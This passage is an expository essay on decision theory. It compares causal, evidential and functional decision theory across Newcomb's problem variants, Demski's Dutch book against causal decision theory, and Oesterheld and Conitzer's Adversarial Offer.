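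High accuracy isn't essential either. Suppose that the simulation is faithful but a careless assistant fills the box wrongly 30% of the time. The predictor is then right 70% of the time, compared with 77% for the category predictor. If the participant is the simulation, taking one box still raises the chance of a full box from 0.3 to 0.7, which is worth $400,000. At even odds of being the simulation, CDT favours one box by $199,500, although it recommends two-boxing against the more accurate predictor.

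### Consciousness and whose money counts

Neal's argument assumes functionalism about consciousness, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who thinks a simulation would have no experiences can infer from her own that she is the real participant. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, and Neal accepts that a simulation without experiences should be treated like prediction from categories.

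The argument also depends on what the simulated participant wants. She receives no money and presumably ceases to exist soon after choosing. A participant who would care only about her own fate if simulated should take both boxes, because her choice matters to her only if she is real. Neal doubts that such selfishness is coherent. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone with no concern for a near-perfect copy of herself would seem to have no reason to care about her own future. One could answer that she will turn into her future self, whereas the simulation won't turn into the real participant. But a participant who is equally likely to be real or simulated needs only a little concern for the other to justify taking one box. She should take one box if, as a simulation, she would value a dollar for the real participant at more than a tenth of a cent for herself.

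Neal concedes that this may not be Newcomb's problem, because participants are supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes. In that case, he says, a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction isn't possible. Either way, he thinks the appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor is no longer an argument for EDT over CDT. The possibility of being simulated only partly explains that appeal, since many people who favour one box have never considered it.

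### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that can't simulate people accurately might run several simulations with different random details and go with the majority. Neal works out the case of three simulations in which every participant, real or simulated, uses a random device that selects one box with probability *p*. At least two of the three simulated participants then take one box with probability

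$$q = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

The real participant receives 1,000,000 × *q* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. This average is highest when *p* is about 0.99983, so the best plan is to take both boxes about one time in 6,000. That plan averages $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box.

The gain is tiny, but it shows that always one-boxing isn't quite the best plan. If everyone else is certain to take one box, a simulated participant who takes both is outvoted, so the box is still filled, and a real participant who takes both gains $1,000.

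A participant can get the same answer from her own point of view. She has a one in four chance of being real and a three in four chance of being simulated. If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}(1{,}000) + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 2p(1-p)(1{,}000{,}000)$$

This is zero at *p* = 0.99983. Two-boxing looks better if *p* rises above this value, and one-boxing looks better if *p* falls slightly below it, so the participant has a reason to return to it.

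The expression is also zero at about 0.00017 and negative below that. A participant who is practically certain that the others will take both boxes therefore has a causal reason to do the same, and if they all reason this way, the real participant gets $1,000. This can't happen with a single simulation, because the simulated participant's choice alone determines the prediction.

### Which predictions depend on the agent's procedure?

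FDT can recommend one box to an agent that is sure it isn't a simulation. Its recommendation is based on whether the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. They illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but both displays depend on the sum. An accurate model of an agent is related to the agent in the same way, and if the model is imperfect, the dependence is weaker. If both calculators happen to be pink, that correlation doesn't count, because changing the colour of one wouldn't change the colour of the other.

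Yudkowsky (2010) had already drawn this distinction in *Timeless Decision Theory* (TDT). TDT represents the agent's decision as the output of a computation that other processes may also carry out, and it recommends one box in Newcomb's problem. In a medical case, a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Gum gives some protection, and among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Here TDT agrees with causal decision theory and recommends chewing gum, because whether somebody has the gene doesn't depend on how she reasons.

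With a 99% accurate predictor, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that one-boxing is worth $990,000 under FDT and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same values in the standard problem. But their model treats every correct prediction as the result of dependence and every error as an unrelated accident, so the whole 99% counts in favour of one-boxing. A real predictor might follow an accurate model of the agent's reasoning with probability *d* and otherwise use demographic data unrelated to that reasoning. A different output from the agent's procedure would then change the probability of a full box by *d*, so FDT favours one-boxing when *d* is above 0.001. EDT has the same threshold, but *d* could be zero for a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

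FDT's advice can also change with a small change in the predictor's errors. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer threatens to cause $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000, and makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. Being an agent who refuses then costs $900 on average, and being one who pays costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing even after the threat has arrived. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and FDT would recommend paying. (The paper prints 0.011%, apparently a slip.)

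### Why the agent's knowledge matters less to FDT

EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing to an agent that can see the million. FDT recommends one-boxing even then, provided that the predictor filled the box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. The agent reasons that if its decision procedure responded to a full box by taking both, an accurate predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, Yudkowsky and Soares's method gives an expected payoff of about $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. They admit that one-boxing here looks strange, but reply that agents who do it nearly always find the box full. A causal theorist would still object that the agent is giving up $1,000 it can see.

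The two rules can therefore give different recommendations to an agent who knows everything the prediction is based on. When the predictor asks people to write down what they will do and misreads one form in ten, EDT recommends both boxes to a participant who remembers writing "one box". FDT's recommendation depends on how she came to write it. If she worked through the problem and wrote down her conclusion, the form records an earlier run of the same procedure. Had that procedure favoured both boxes, she would have written "both boxes", so FDT values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. But if she copied her neighbour's answer, the form doesn't depend on her procedure, and FDT recommends both boxes.

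### The disputed case of base rates

The case of a predictor that uses birthplace and brain volume seems to be like that of the pink calculators. The agent's procedure determines neither fact, so FDT should recommend taking both boxes. However, the predictor's statistics record other people's choices, and some of those people may have reasoned as the agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that even two species that have never met could arrive at the same decision procedure. Suppose a share *s* of the people in the agent's category use the agent's procedure, and the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the category's one-boxing rate. A different output from that procedure would change the rate, and so the chance of a full box, by *s*. FDT would then recommend taking one box if more than one in a thousand people in the category used the procedure.

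It isn't clear whether those people include everyone who finds the same argument convincing, or only those who would go through the same steps from the same beliefs. FDT has no measure of similarity, so it doesn't settle whether *s* is nearly zero or quite large.

A scan of inclinations raises a similar difficulty, because an inclination might be an input to the agent's decision procedure or an early product of it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the smoking case, the lesion gives people a liking for smoking, and deciding differently wouldn't change who has the lesion. By the same reasoning, FDT recommends taking both boxes if the scan detects only a liking. If the scan instead detects an early product of the procedure, like the first digits of a sum, FDT recommends taking one box. A real scan might well detect both kinds of inclination.

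Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that researchers have methods for inferring causal structure from observation and experiment, but none for inferring subjunctive dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which favours the theory, acknowledges the same problem. The agent must also imagine a fixed mathematical function giving an output that it doesn't give, and there is no satisfactory account of how to reason about such logical impossibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical difficulty, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible.

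In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. Suppose a lesion makes people likely to one-box and also, through some physical process, causes the opaque box to be full. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the lesion has this effect because someone checks for it and fills the box when they find it. That person is making a prediction, but it is hard to see why this should reverse FDT's advice. A defender of FDT can reply that the advice stays the same, because the person still hasn't modelled the agent's reasoning. This is consistent, but it means that FDT recommends two-boxing against many of the predictors that could produce a Newcomb problem in practice.

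### Committing before the prediction

CDT can recommend committing to one box in advance. Yudkowsky imagines people who can make resolutions they cannot reconsider. If one of them resolves, before the predictor examines her, to take only one box, her resolution causes the predictor to fill it. CDT therefore recommends the resolution, although she will later wish she could take both boxes. In the gum case, CDT gives her no reason to resolve to avoid gum, because no resolution can change her genes. Yudkowsky concludes that the two problems differ in structure, though many two-boxers treat them as the same.

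The resolution costs $1,000, so it is worth making only if it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001. Sjölander's comparison of whole populations had the same threshold. Both cases depend on whether the predictor can detect the change, not on how accurate it has been.

A participant in Neal's first category who privately resolves to take one box still has a 0.139 chance of finding it full, so the resolution lowers her expected payoff from $140,000 to $139,000. If the predictor scans first feelings, the result depends on whether the resolution changes her feeling. If she still feels drawn to both boxes, the predictor leaves the box empty, and she gets nothing if she keeps her resolution. A simulation started after she made the resolution would include it, so the box would almost certainly be full.

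A commitment has no effect on the contents once the examination is over, so CDT recommends giving up CDT for future predictions while continuing to follow it for those already made. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious fault, because they think a correct theory should endorse its own use. They say James Joyce accepts the inconsistency as rational. The causal theorist has a reasonable defence, since the advice changes exactly when the commitment stops having an effect.

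An agent using a policy-based rule works out which policy would have been best to adopt before the prediction and follows it, even if it never resolved to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave as though one had. This earns the million only if the predictor can tell that the agent will behave that way.

The answer also depends on whether one person or everyone adopts the policy. If one person adopts a policy of one-boxing, statistics on birthplace and education hardly change. If everyone adopts it and the predictor measures the rates again, every box will be full and everyone will get $1,000,000. If everyone adopts two-boxing, each person will get $1,000. The rule doesn't determine whether the agent should choose for itself or for everyone like it.

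"Always one-box" is therefore poor advice for somebody who knows how often the predictor fills the box for people born in the same place as her. EDT and CDT recommend that she take both boxes, and so does FDT unless enough of those people share her procedure. "Always two-box" is no better as general advice, because every rule in the table can recommend one box when the predictor runs the agent's reasoning.

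| Rule | Statistics about people like the agent | Scan of the agent's inclinations | Run of the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Both boxes if the agent knows its category and the filling rate; often one box if it doesn't | Both boxes if the agent knows everything the scan detected; often one box if it doesn't | One box |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | **Disputed:** one box if the agent might be the simulation and would care about the real participant's money; otherwise both |
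| FDT and TDT | **Disputed:** both boxes, unless enough of the people measured share the agent's procedure | **Disputed:** one box if the inclinations are products of the procedure; both if they are inputs to it | One box |
| Policy chosen before the prediction | **Disputed:** both boxes if the policy is for one agent; one box if it is for everyone and the predictor measures again | One box if the scan can detect the policy; otherwise both | One box, or very nearly always one box if there are several simulations |

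## How can a rule that separates causal from evidential value be made to lose money?

An agent that follows CDT still has beliefs about what its choice would indicate, for instance, that the opaque box is probably empty if it takes both. Under CDT, it gives these beliefs no weight when choosing between the boxes, but they matter when it bets in advance on how the choice will turn out. The agent therefore has two ways to value the same bet. In 2020 Demski described how a bookmaker could profit by selling the bet at one valuation and buying it back at the other.

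### A contract on taking both boxes

Demski's Dutch book can start from any act *a* to which the agent gives some probability and whose causal and evidential values differ. Suppose that cdt(*a*) is the higher. Just before the decision, the bookmaker offers a contract. If the agent performs *a*, the contract pays cdt(*a*) minus whatever the agent gets from the original problem. If the agent does anything else, the contract is void. (When edt(*a*) is higher, the contract pays what the agent gets minus cdt(*a*).)

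At this stage the coming choice is just one more fact that buying the contract won't influence, so even CDT tells the agent to use its ordinary conditional probabilities. Before acting, it therefore values the contract at

$$P(a)\,\big|\mathrm{cdt}(a) - \mathrm{edt}(a)\big|$$

The bookmaker charges 2*d*, which is less than this. Then, as the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for *d*, so the agent can now perform each act with or without selling. If the agent performs *a*, its causal value for the contract is cdt(*a*) − cdt(*a*) = 0. If it performs any other act, the contract is void. The agent therefore prefers to sell whichever act it performs, and ends up *d* poorer.

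Take Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor and an agent whose act credence in one-boxing is 0.1. The probability of a full box is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. That gives:

- cdt(two-boxing) = 0.18 × 1,001,000 + 0.82 × 1,000 = 181,000
- edt(two-boxing) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

The contract pays $181,000 minus the agent's winnings if the agent takes both boxes. If the opaque box is empty, the agent wins $1,000 and the contract pays $180,000. If the box is full, the agent wins $1,001,000 and owes the bookmaker $820,000. Beforehand, the agent thinks a two-boxer has a 90% chance of an empty box, so the contract is worth $80,000 if the agent takes both boxes. The agent is 90% sure it will do so, so it would pay up to $72,000 for the contract.

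The bookmaker asks only $20,000, and the agent buys. While choosing, it uses 0.18 as the probability of a full box whichever act it considers:

$$0.82 \times 180{,}000 - 0.18 \times 820{,}000 = 0$$

The bookmaker offers $10,000 for the contract and the agent sells. The agent has lost $10,000, whatever it chose and whatever was in the box.

This bookmaker can set the terms and the price without knowing what the agent will choose. It needs to know only the two values of the act and the agent's credence in it, all of which the agent knows too.

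Demski rejects the suggestion that the agent has changed its mind between the two offers, because it has learned nothing in between. It has considered what would happen if it took both boxes, but hasn't found out that it will. He adds that new information wouldn't excuse the loss anyway. An agent can reasonably buy a bet and later sell it for less because of bad news, but if it will sell at a loss whatever the news, it shouldn't have bought.

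### What happens when the agent is nearly sure?

The causal value of two-boxing exceeds the evidential value because CDT uses the overall probability of a full box, which includes the chance that the agent one-boxes. With *p* as the credence in one-boxing, the difference is

$$\mathrm{cdt}(\text{two-boxing}) - \mathrm{edt}(\text{two-boxing}) = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.8\,p$$

The 0.8 is the gap between the probability of a full box given one-boxing (0.9) and given two-boxing (0.1). As the agent becomes sure of taking both boxes, *p* and the difference both approach zero. The table assumes the bookmaker rewrites the contract to match each credence.

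| Credence in one-boxing | P(full) | cdt(two-boxing) | edt(two-boxing) | Most the agent would pay for the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $501,000 | $101,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | $181,000 | $101,000 | $72,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.108 | $109,000 | $101,000 | $7,920 |
| 0.001 | 0.1008 | $101,800 | $101,000 | $799 |
| 0 | 0.1 | $101,000 | $101,000 | $0 |

The last column is the difference in value multiplied by 1 − *p*, or a million dollars times *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap. This equals a million dollars times the covariance between the agent's choice and the filling of the box. A contract on one-boxing has the same ceiling. At *p* = 0.1 the two rules disagree about the value of one-boxing by $720,000, but the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that it will one-box, so the agent would again pay at most $72,000.

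The disagreement about one-boxing remains when the agent is certain of its choice, but the bookmaker can't profit from it, because a contract on an act that the agent is certain not to perform is certain to be void. Demski accepts this limit but gets a weaker result for such acts by supplying a value for edt(*a*) where the usual formula gives none. The bookmaker can then pay the agent to hold a contract on the excluded act and later charge a fee to cancel it. Nobody makes a sure profit, because the agent never performs the act. But CDT still ranks performing the act and paying the fee above performing the act and keeping the contract, while the evidential valuation ranks them in the opposite order.

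### Death in Damascus

The idea began with a game of matching pennies. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), posted under the name abramdemski, the opponent sees the agent's coin before playing. The agent always gets 0, but would have got 1 by choosing the other side. A causal agent learns to choose unpredictably and values each side at ½, so it would keep playing even if it could collect ¼ by not playing. (The post attributes this choice to EDT, apparently by mistake, since it has just said that EDT expects 0.) Demski suspected that a bookmaker could exploit this mistaken value of ½, and early in 2019 he found a way, using a better-known story.

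In *Death in Damascus*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) tell the original story of a traveller whose movements Death has predicted. He meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that their appointment had always been there. Under CDT, whichever city he expects to be in, the other looks safer. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a causal agent here reasons as though Death could foresee everything about the agent except its final decision.

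In Demski's version, Death never errs, and the agent settles on giving each city a 50% chance. CDT gives the agent an even chance of survival in either city. As part of the same act, the agent can make a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if it survives. CDT values this bet at 1.5 − 1, or half a unit, so the agent takes it. Once the agent has committed to a city, it returns to its ordinary beliefs and is certain it will die. The bookmaker then offers it half a unit in return for 3 units if it survives. The agent accepts because it doesn't expect to have to pay. The two payments of 3 would cancel if it survived, so the agent loses half a unit either way.

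The agent uses the causal valuation first and the evidential one afterwards, the reverse of the order in the 2020 version. The bookmaker also makes the later offer whether or not the agent took the side bet. If the agent knew it would get the later offer only by betting, it would foresee a sure loss of half a unit and decline to bet. When the offer is coming either way, the agent expects to accept it. By the causal valuation it uses at the original choice, accepting would lose it one unit on average, and the side bet halves that loss.

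The Newcomb contract needs the same precaution. An agent that knows it will sell for $10,000 has no reason to buy for $20,000. So the bookmaker should offer $10,000 for the contract even to an agent that hasn't bought one. While choosing, such an agent would accept the offer and take on the bookmaker's side of the contract, because it would then regard that obligation as costing nothing. Beforehand, it expects the obligation to cost $72,000, which leaves an expected loss of $62,000 after the $10,000 payment. If it buys the contract and sells it back, it loses only $10,000 for certain, so an agent that foresees everything still buys.

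In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, Demski called the 2019 version a rough sketch and asked what a general theorem would have to assume. He answered with the 2020 version, where the difficult assumption was the one about positive act credences.

### When the predictor knows no more than the agent

If the agent already has everything that the prediction is based on, its act gives it no further evidence about the box, so cdt(*a*) and edt(*a*) are equal for both acts and the bookmaker has no difference to exploit. This can happen with the predictor that asks people what they intend and misreads one form in ten. An agent who remembers writing "both boxes" puts the chance of a full box at 0.1 and values two-boxing at $101,000 by either rule. A contract paying $101,000 minus winnings is therefore worth nothing to the agent before or during the choice, even though the predictor is right about 90%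 of the time.

By contrast, the predictor that could see only a hidden trait was right just 55% of the time, but the covariance between the agent's choice and whether the opaque box was filled was 0.025. A bookmaker could then charge a causal agent up to $25,000 for a contract.

The same argument applies to TDT. Demski uses "CDT" for any rule that values an act by supposing a change and tracing what would follow through physical or logical connections, so the term covers TDT. Since an agent's own knowledge can screen off a prediction, he concludes that TDT must either take both boxes against a predictor that knows no more than the agent or be open to his Dutch book. He calls this unfortunate.

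Suppose the agent worked through the problem, wrote "one box" on the form, and remembers doing so. The agent believes the box has a 0.9 chance of being full whatever it does now, so edt(two-boxing) is $901,000. Under TDT, the form is the output of the same computation the agent is now running, so two-boxing is worth only $101,000. The bookmaker writes a contract that pays the agent's winnings minus $101,000 if the agent takes both boxes. If the agent thinks it has a 1% chance of doing that, it values the contract at $8,000. The bookmaker can sell the contract to the agent for $2,000 and buy it back for $1,000 during the choice, when its value under TDT is zero. An agent with the same memory who followed ordinary CDT would be safe from this scheme.

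Demski's choice for TDT leaves out one option. TDT can one-box against such a predictor without being exploited if it is certain that it will one-box. On these figures, TDT and EDT agree that one-boxing is worth $900,000, so the bookmaker can use only a contract on two-boxing. An agent certain to one-box wouldn't pay anything for that contract.

### Must the agent switch to EDT?

Demski doesn't think his argument favours EDT. The argument implies that causal and evidential values must agree for any act the agent might perform, but a rule can meet that requirement and still compute its causal values in its own way. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he argues that a rule should do both, partly because he thinks EDT goes wrong in the Troll Bridge puzzle. His preferred rule would match the conditional probabilities in situations that actually arise, but could depart from them in hypothetical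 ones.

He illustrates the difficulty with a repeated Newcomb problem. The small box holds $1, the large one holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. An agent might start with either of two hypotheses about what its acts would bring:

| Hypothesis | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical causation only | 10 × *p* | 1 + 10 × *p* |
| Logical connections count too | 10 | 1 |

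If the agent is evenly divided, one-boxing is worth $5 and two-boxing $6 under the physical hypothesis. The agent then gets $10 if it one-boxes and $1 if it two-boxes, as the logical hypothesis implies. Repeated rounds need not discredit the physical hypothesis, because an agent that takes one box and finds $10 can conclude that two-boxing would have paid $11, and it never observes what the other choice would have paid. Demski suspects that an agent could go on believing this forever.

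Experience thus corrects the agent's view of what it did, but not its view of what it might have done instead. The Dutch book gives the agent a reason to correct the latter too, since the agent loses money if it uses the wrong values while it is still undecided. Demski reports that a colleague who had defended a more permissive theory, which allowed two-boxing as a reasonable response to Newcomb's problem, came round after hearing the argument. But Demski lists as an open question which extra constraints would produce the agreement he wants.

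### Where does the doubt come from?

Demski suggests several reasons why an agent that knows its own decision rule might still not know what it will do. Designers sometimes make a learning agent try every act occasionally, which he calls *epsilon-exploration*. An agent might refuse to perform any act that it can prove it will perform, so that it can never predict itself with certainty. Or it might need to regard its options as open.

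Alex Mennen argued that the Dutch book fails if the doubt comes from forced exploration. MIRI (2021), the research institute where Demski worked, called this a thoughtful critique in its newsletter. Suppose the agent intends to take both boxes, but 10% of the time something forces it to take only one, and the predictor foresees these forced choices as accurately as any others. The bookmaker sells the agent a contract on one-boxing for $20,000. The agent then prefers to take both boxes and sell the contract back for $10,000. If it does, it loses $10,000. But if exploration forces it to take one box, it may still be holding the contract, which is then worth $720,000 on average, so the agent isn't guaranteed to lose money, as a Dutch book requires. Mennen says that if the agent could decide in advance whether to sell in the forced cases, it would keep the contract, because the causal value of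 one-boxing describes what happens when the agent *chooses* one box, not when something overrides its choice.

As stated, this objection doesn't affect the contract on two-boxing, because the agent intends to take both boxes and the sale goes through in exactly the cases the contract covers. But Mennen's distinction between choosing and acting can protect the agent there too. If the agent controls only its intention, the forced choices are among the facts it can't affect. An agent that intends to take both boxes then has a 90% chance of doing so, and when it does, there is a 90% chance that the box is empty. It values the contract at $72,000 both before and during the choice, and won't sell it for $10,000.

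Demski replies that this confuses the agent with the theory. The exploring agent may not lose money, but CDT is supposed to give good advice to any agent, and it advises this one to accept the losing trades. Causal theorists can't easily reject this use of the theory, because they make a similar demand of EDT. They use the smoking lesion case against it, although it is hard to see how someone who follows either theory could end up in that case, where the lesion influences whether people smoke. Demski's reply works if CDT's options are acts, but not if they are intentions, because then CDT advises the agent to keep the contract.

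Mennen's other objection is that the agent may be unsure of its choice only because it expects to learn something, or to finish thinking, before it acts. In the Newcomb example, the $181,000 in the contract comes from the agent's credence of 0.1 in one-boxing. If the agent has become certain of two-boxing by the time it chooses, its probability for a full box has dropped to 0.1 and cdt(two-boxing) to $101,000. The contract is then worth $80,000 to the agent, even by causal reckoning. The bookmaker couldn't have sold it for more than $72,000, so no buy-back price is both profitable for the bookmaker and acceptable to the agent.

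With the prices used above, the agent doesn't have to become certain of two-boxing to spoil the book. It keeps the contract if its credence in one-boxing drops from 10% to anything below 8.75%. If the bookmaker sold at $71,000 and bought back at $70,000, the book would still work after a fall to 1.25%, but the profit would be only $1,000. Having the contract refer to whatever cdt(two-boxing) turns out to be at the moment of choice wouldn't help either. Mennen points out that the agent would see from the start that the contract would be worthless, and wouldn't buy it.

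Demski answers that an agent with limited computing power can be unsure of its choice until it makes it, even if the choice follows from its own rule. He draws on *logical induction*, a theory of how beliefs about mathematical facts should develop when there isn't time to prove everything. In that theory, bookmakers may win a little money from an agent, but not an unlimited amount. He conjectures that if an agent remains unsure of its choices over a series of similar decisions, its causal values should converge on its evidential ones. He also thinks that a far-sighted agent whose causal and evidential values differ has a reason to try the doubtful act and see which value is right, unless it fears that a single trial would be disastrous.

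The argument is therefore weaker for Newcomb's problem than for Death in Damascus. CDT recommends two-boxing at every credence, so an agent that knows it follows CDT has little reason to think there is a 10% chance that it will one-box. In Death in Damascus, CDT gives no stable advice, so the agent's uncertainty comes from the rule itself. A causal theorist can avoid the Newcomb contract by saying that causal and evidential values need to agree only for the act that the agent is sure to perform. But Demski notes that this is a real concession, since it rules out the usual causal treatment of Death in Damascus, where the agent expects an even chance of survival from either act and the true chance is zero.

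### The cosmic ray and the size of the bets

Alex Appel raised a different problem for the 2019 version. An agent chooses between a left-hand path, worth 0, and a right-hand path, worth −10. It would almost never go right unless a cosmic ray had disrupted its decision, in which case it would lose another 1,000. CDT therefore values going right at about −10, and EDT at about −1,010. To profit from this difference, the bookmaker seemingly has to get the agent to go right. It could offer a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit. But the bet makes going right the sensible choice, so going right is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray, and the difference between the two values disappears.

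Demski replied with much smaller bets. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million, and the chance that the agent goes right merely to explore is one in a billion. Before the decision, the agent can pay a millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 units if a ray hits it and it goes right. The bet is worth two millionths, so the agent buys it. During the decision, the agent can sell the bet for a tenth of a millionth. It sells because it is about to go left, and CDT gives going right zero probability on the supposition that it goes left. The agent has lost nine tenths of a millionth of a unit, and the bets were too small to affect its choice of path.

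One of Demski's readers compared such a bet to seizure insurance for someone who fears pressing a harmful button during a fit. She would be foolish to cancel the insurance after deciding not to press the button, because her decision doesn't prevent the fit. The reader suggested treating the output of the decision as the act, and the fit as part of the environment. If the agent in Appel's case does this, deciding to go left still leaves a one in a million chance of being hit by the cosmic ray and going right. The bet is worth two millionths throughout, so the agent doesn't sell it. Armendt made the same point about the tickle defence, with slips in place of the cosmic ray.

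Demski also uses small bets to address the worry that buying a contract on an act might change the agent's mind about it. If the Newcomb contract is scaled down a thousandfold, it pays $181 minus a thousandth of the winnings. The agent would pay up to $72 for it, too little to outweigh the $1,000 advantage that CDT gives to two-boxing. Demski admits that scaling doesn't help when two acts are exactly tied, as they are for the undecided traveller in Death in Damascus. The side bet in that case didn't favour either city for a different reason, which is that it paid out on survival in both.

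Demski also has to assume that the agent doesn't expect buying the bet to influence its later choice or cause some disaster. Ordinary Dutch book arguments make the same assumption, usually without stating it. A critic could reply that bets on one's own acts are a special case, because the bettor can decide whether the bet pays. Demski answers that people can bet sensibly on an election in which they also vote. He thinks anyone who wants to exclude them should explain which laws of probability apply to bets on one's own acts instead, but he admits his case isn't fully convincing on this point.

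### Is a loss over two choices a fault?

In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (2018), the philosopher Arif Ahmed had already developed a similar argument and drawn a stronger conclusion. He argues that CDT ignores what an act indicates about things the act doesn't cause, but once the agent has acted, that evidence is relevant to the next decision. A suitable sequence of choices therefore guarantees a loss for an agent who follows CDT, and Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong. He traces the fault to the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own acts, from which they can disregard evidence that any observer would use.

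An earlier case of his, *Newcomb Insurance*, shows how a causal theorist can reply. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if an almost infallible predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. The agent wins $25 or loses $75 by betting that it was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 by betting that it was wrong.

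| Choice and bet | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on a right prediction | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on a wrong prediction | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on a right prediction | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on a wrong prediction | $175 | −$25 |

Once an agent has settled on one box or both, it will bet that the predictor was right. But each plan that includes this bet pays less, whichever prediction was made, than the plan that reverses both the choice and the bet. Two-boxers who object to giving up a certain $1,000 seem to give up a certain gain themselves here, over two steps.

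In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz replies that the agent never gets to choose between whole plans. It can't control its later bet when it chooses boxes, or change which boxes it took when it bets. In this respect, its later self is like another person. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. He admits the result is strange, because CDT gives different advice when the agent makes the two decisions together, even though the agent's desires and its beliefs about the world might be the same at both times.

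The same defence is available against Demski. If the bookmaker will offer to buy the contract regardless, the agent can't prevent its later self from selling, and buying the contract is the best it can do beforehand. This accounts for each trade separately, but the agent still has to protect itself against its own next decision, even though it expects to learn nothing before then.

A reader of Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* proposed a case that is harder to accept. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the sequence, with A following C. An infallible predictor has put nothing in the box that the agent will end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent picked A and now has credence *x* that it will keep it. The causal value of keeping A is 100*x* − 100, and the value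 of switching is 100*x* − 60. Switching is better by $40 whatever *x* is, and the same holds for B and C. The agent therefore pays $60 for an empty box that it could have had for nothing. Schwarz answered that if the predictor can't foresee how an undecided agent will finally act, the agent should remain undecided at first and then not switch. If the predictor can foresee it, he agreed that CDT requires the switch, and called the case worrying.

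## Can a seller profit from causal decision theorists without knowing more than they do?

Demski's contract requires two trades, and a causal theorist can blame the loss on the agent's change of position between them. The Adversarial Offer, from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), is simpler and needs only one purchase. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. He has no coin or other random device whose result she couldn't foresee.

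| | Seller expected him to buy the first box | Seller expected him to buy the second box | Seller expected him to buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first box | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy the second box | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys contains money only if the seller was wrong, so it has a 25% chance of holding $3 and is worth 75 cents on average. He pays $1 for it, an expected loss of 25 cents, so EDT recommends buying neither box.

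CDT recommends buying one. The seller has already filled the boxes, so the causal calculation uses the buyer's unconditional probabilities for what is in them. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be his probabilities that she expected him to buy the first box, the second box and neither. The first box holds money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to

$$2p_0 + p_1 + p_2 = 1 + p_0 \ge 1$$

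Whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, he must therefore assign at least one of the boxes a probability of 1/2 or more of containing the $3. The causal value of buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1, or 50 cents. Once he has paid, he knows which box he chose, and he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem also end up poorer than one-boxers, but they can say they made the best of a bad situation, whereas the buyer could have kept his dollar. The difference also matters in practice, because nobody has much reason to set up Newcomb's problem, but anyone who can predict causal decision theorists has a reason to sell them boxes.

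### Paying to avoid one's own choice

The buyer loses only on average, and the two sides disagree about which averages should guide a choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

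As with Demski's contract, CDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities for a future choice. On Monday the buyer knows he will buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents by doing so. Paying 20 cents is better, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An agent who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

The seller might instead let the buyer return the box for a small fee. But a buyer who foresaw this might not buy the box, which is why the seller makes the extra offer before the sale.

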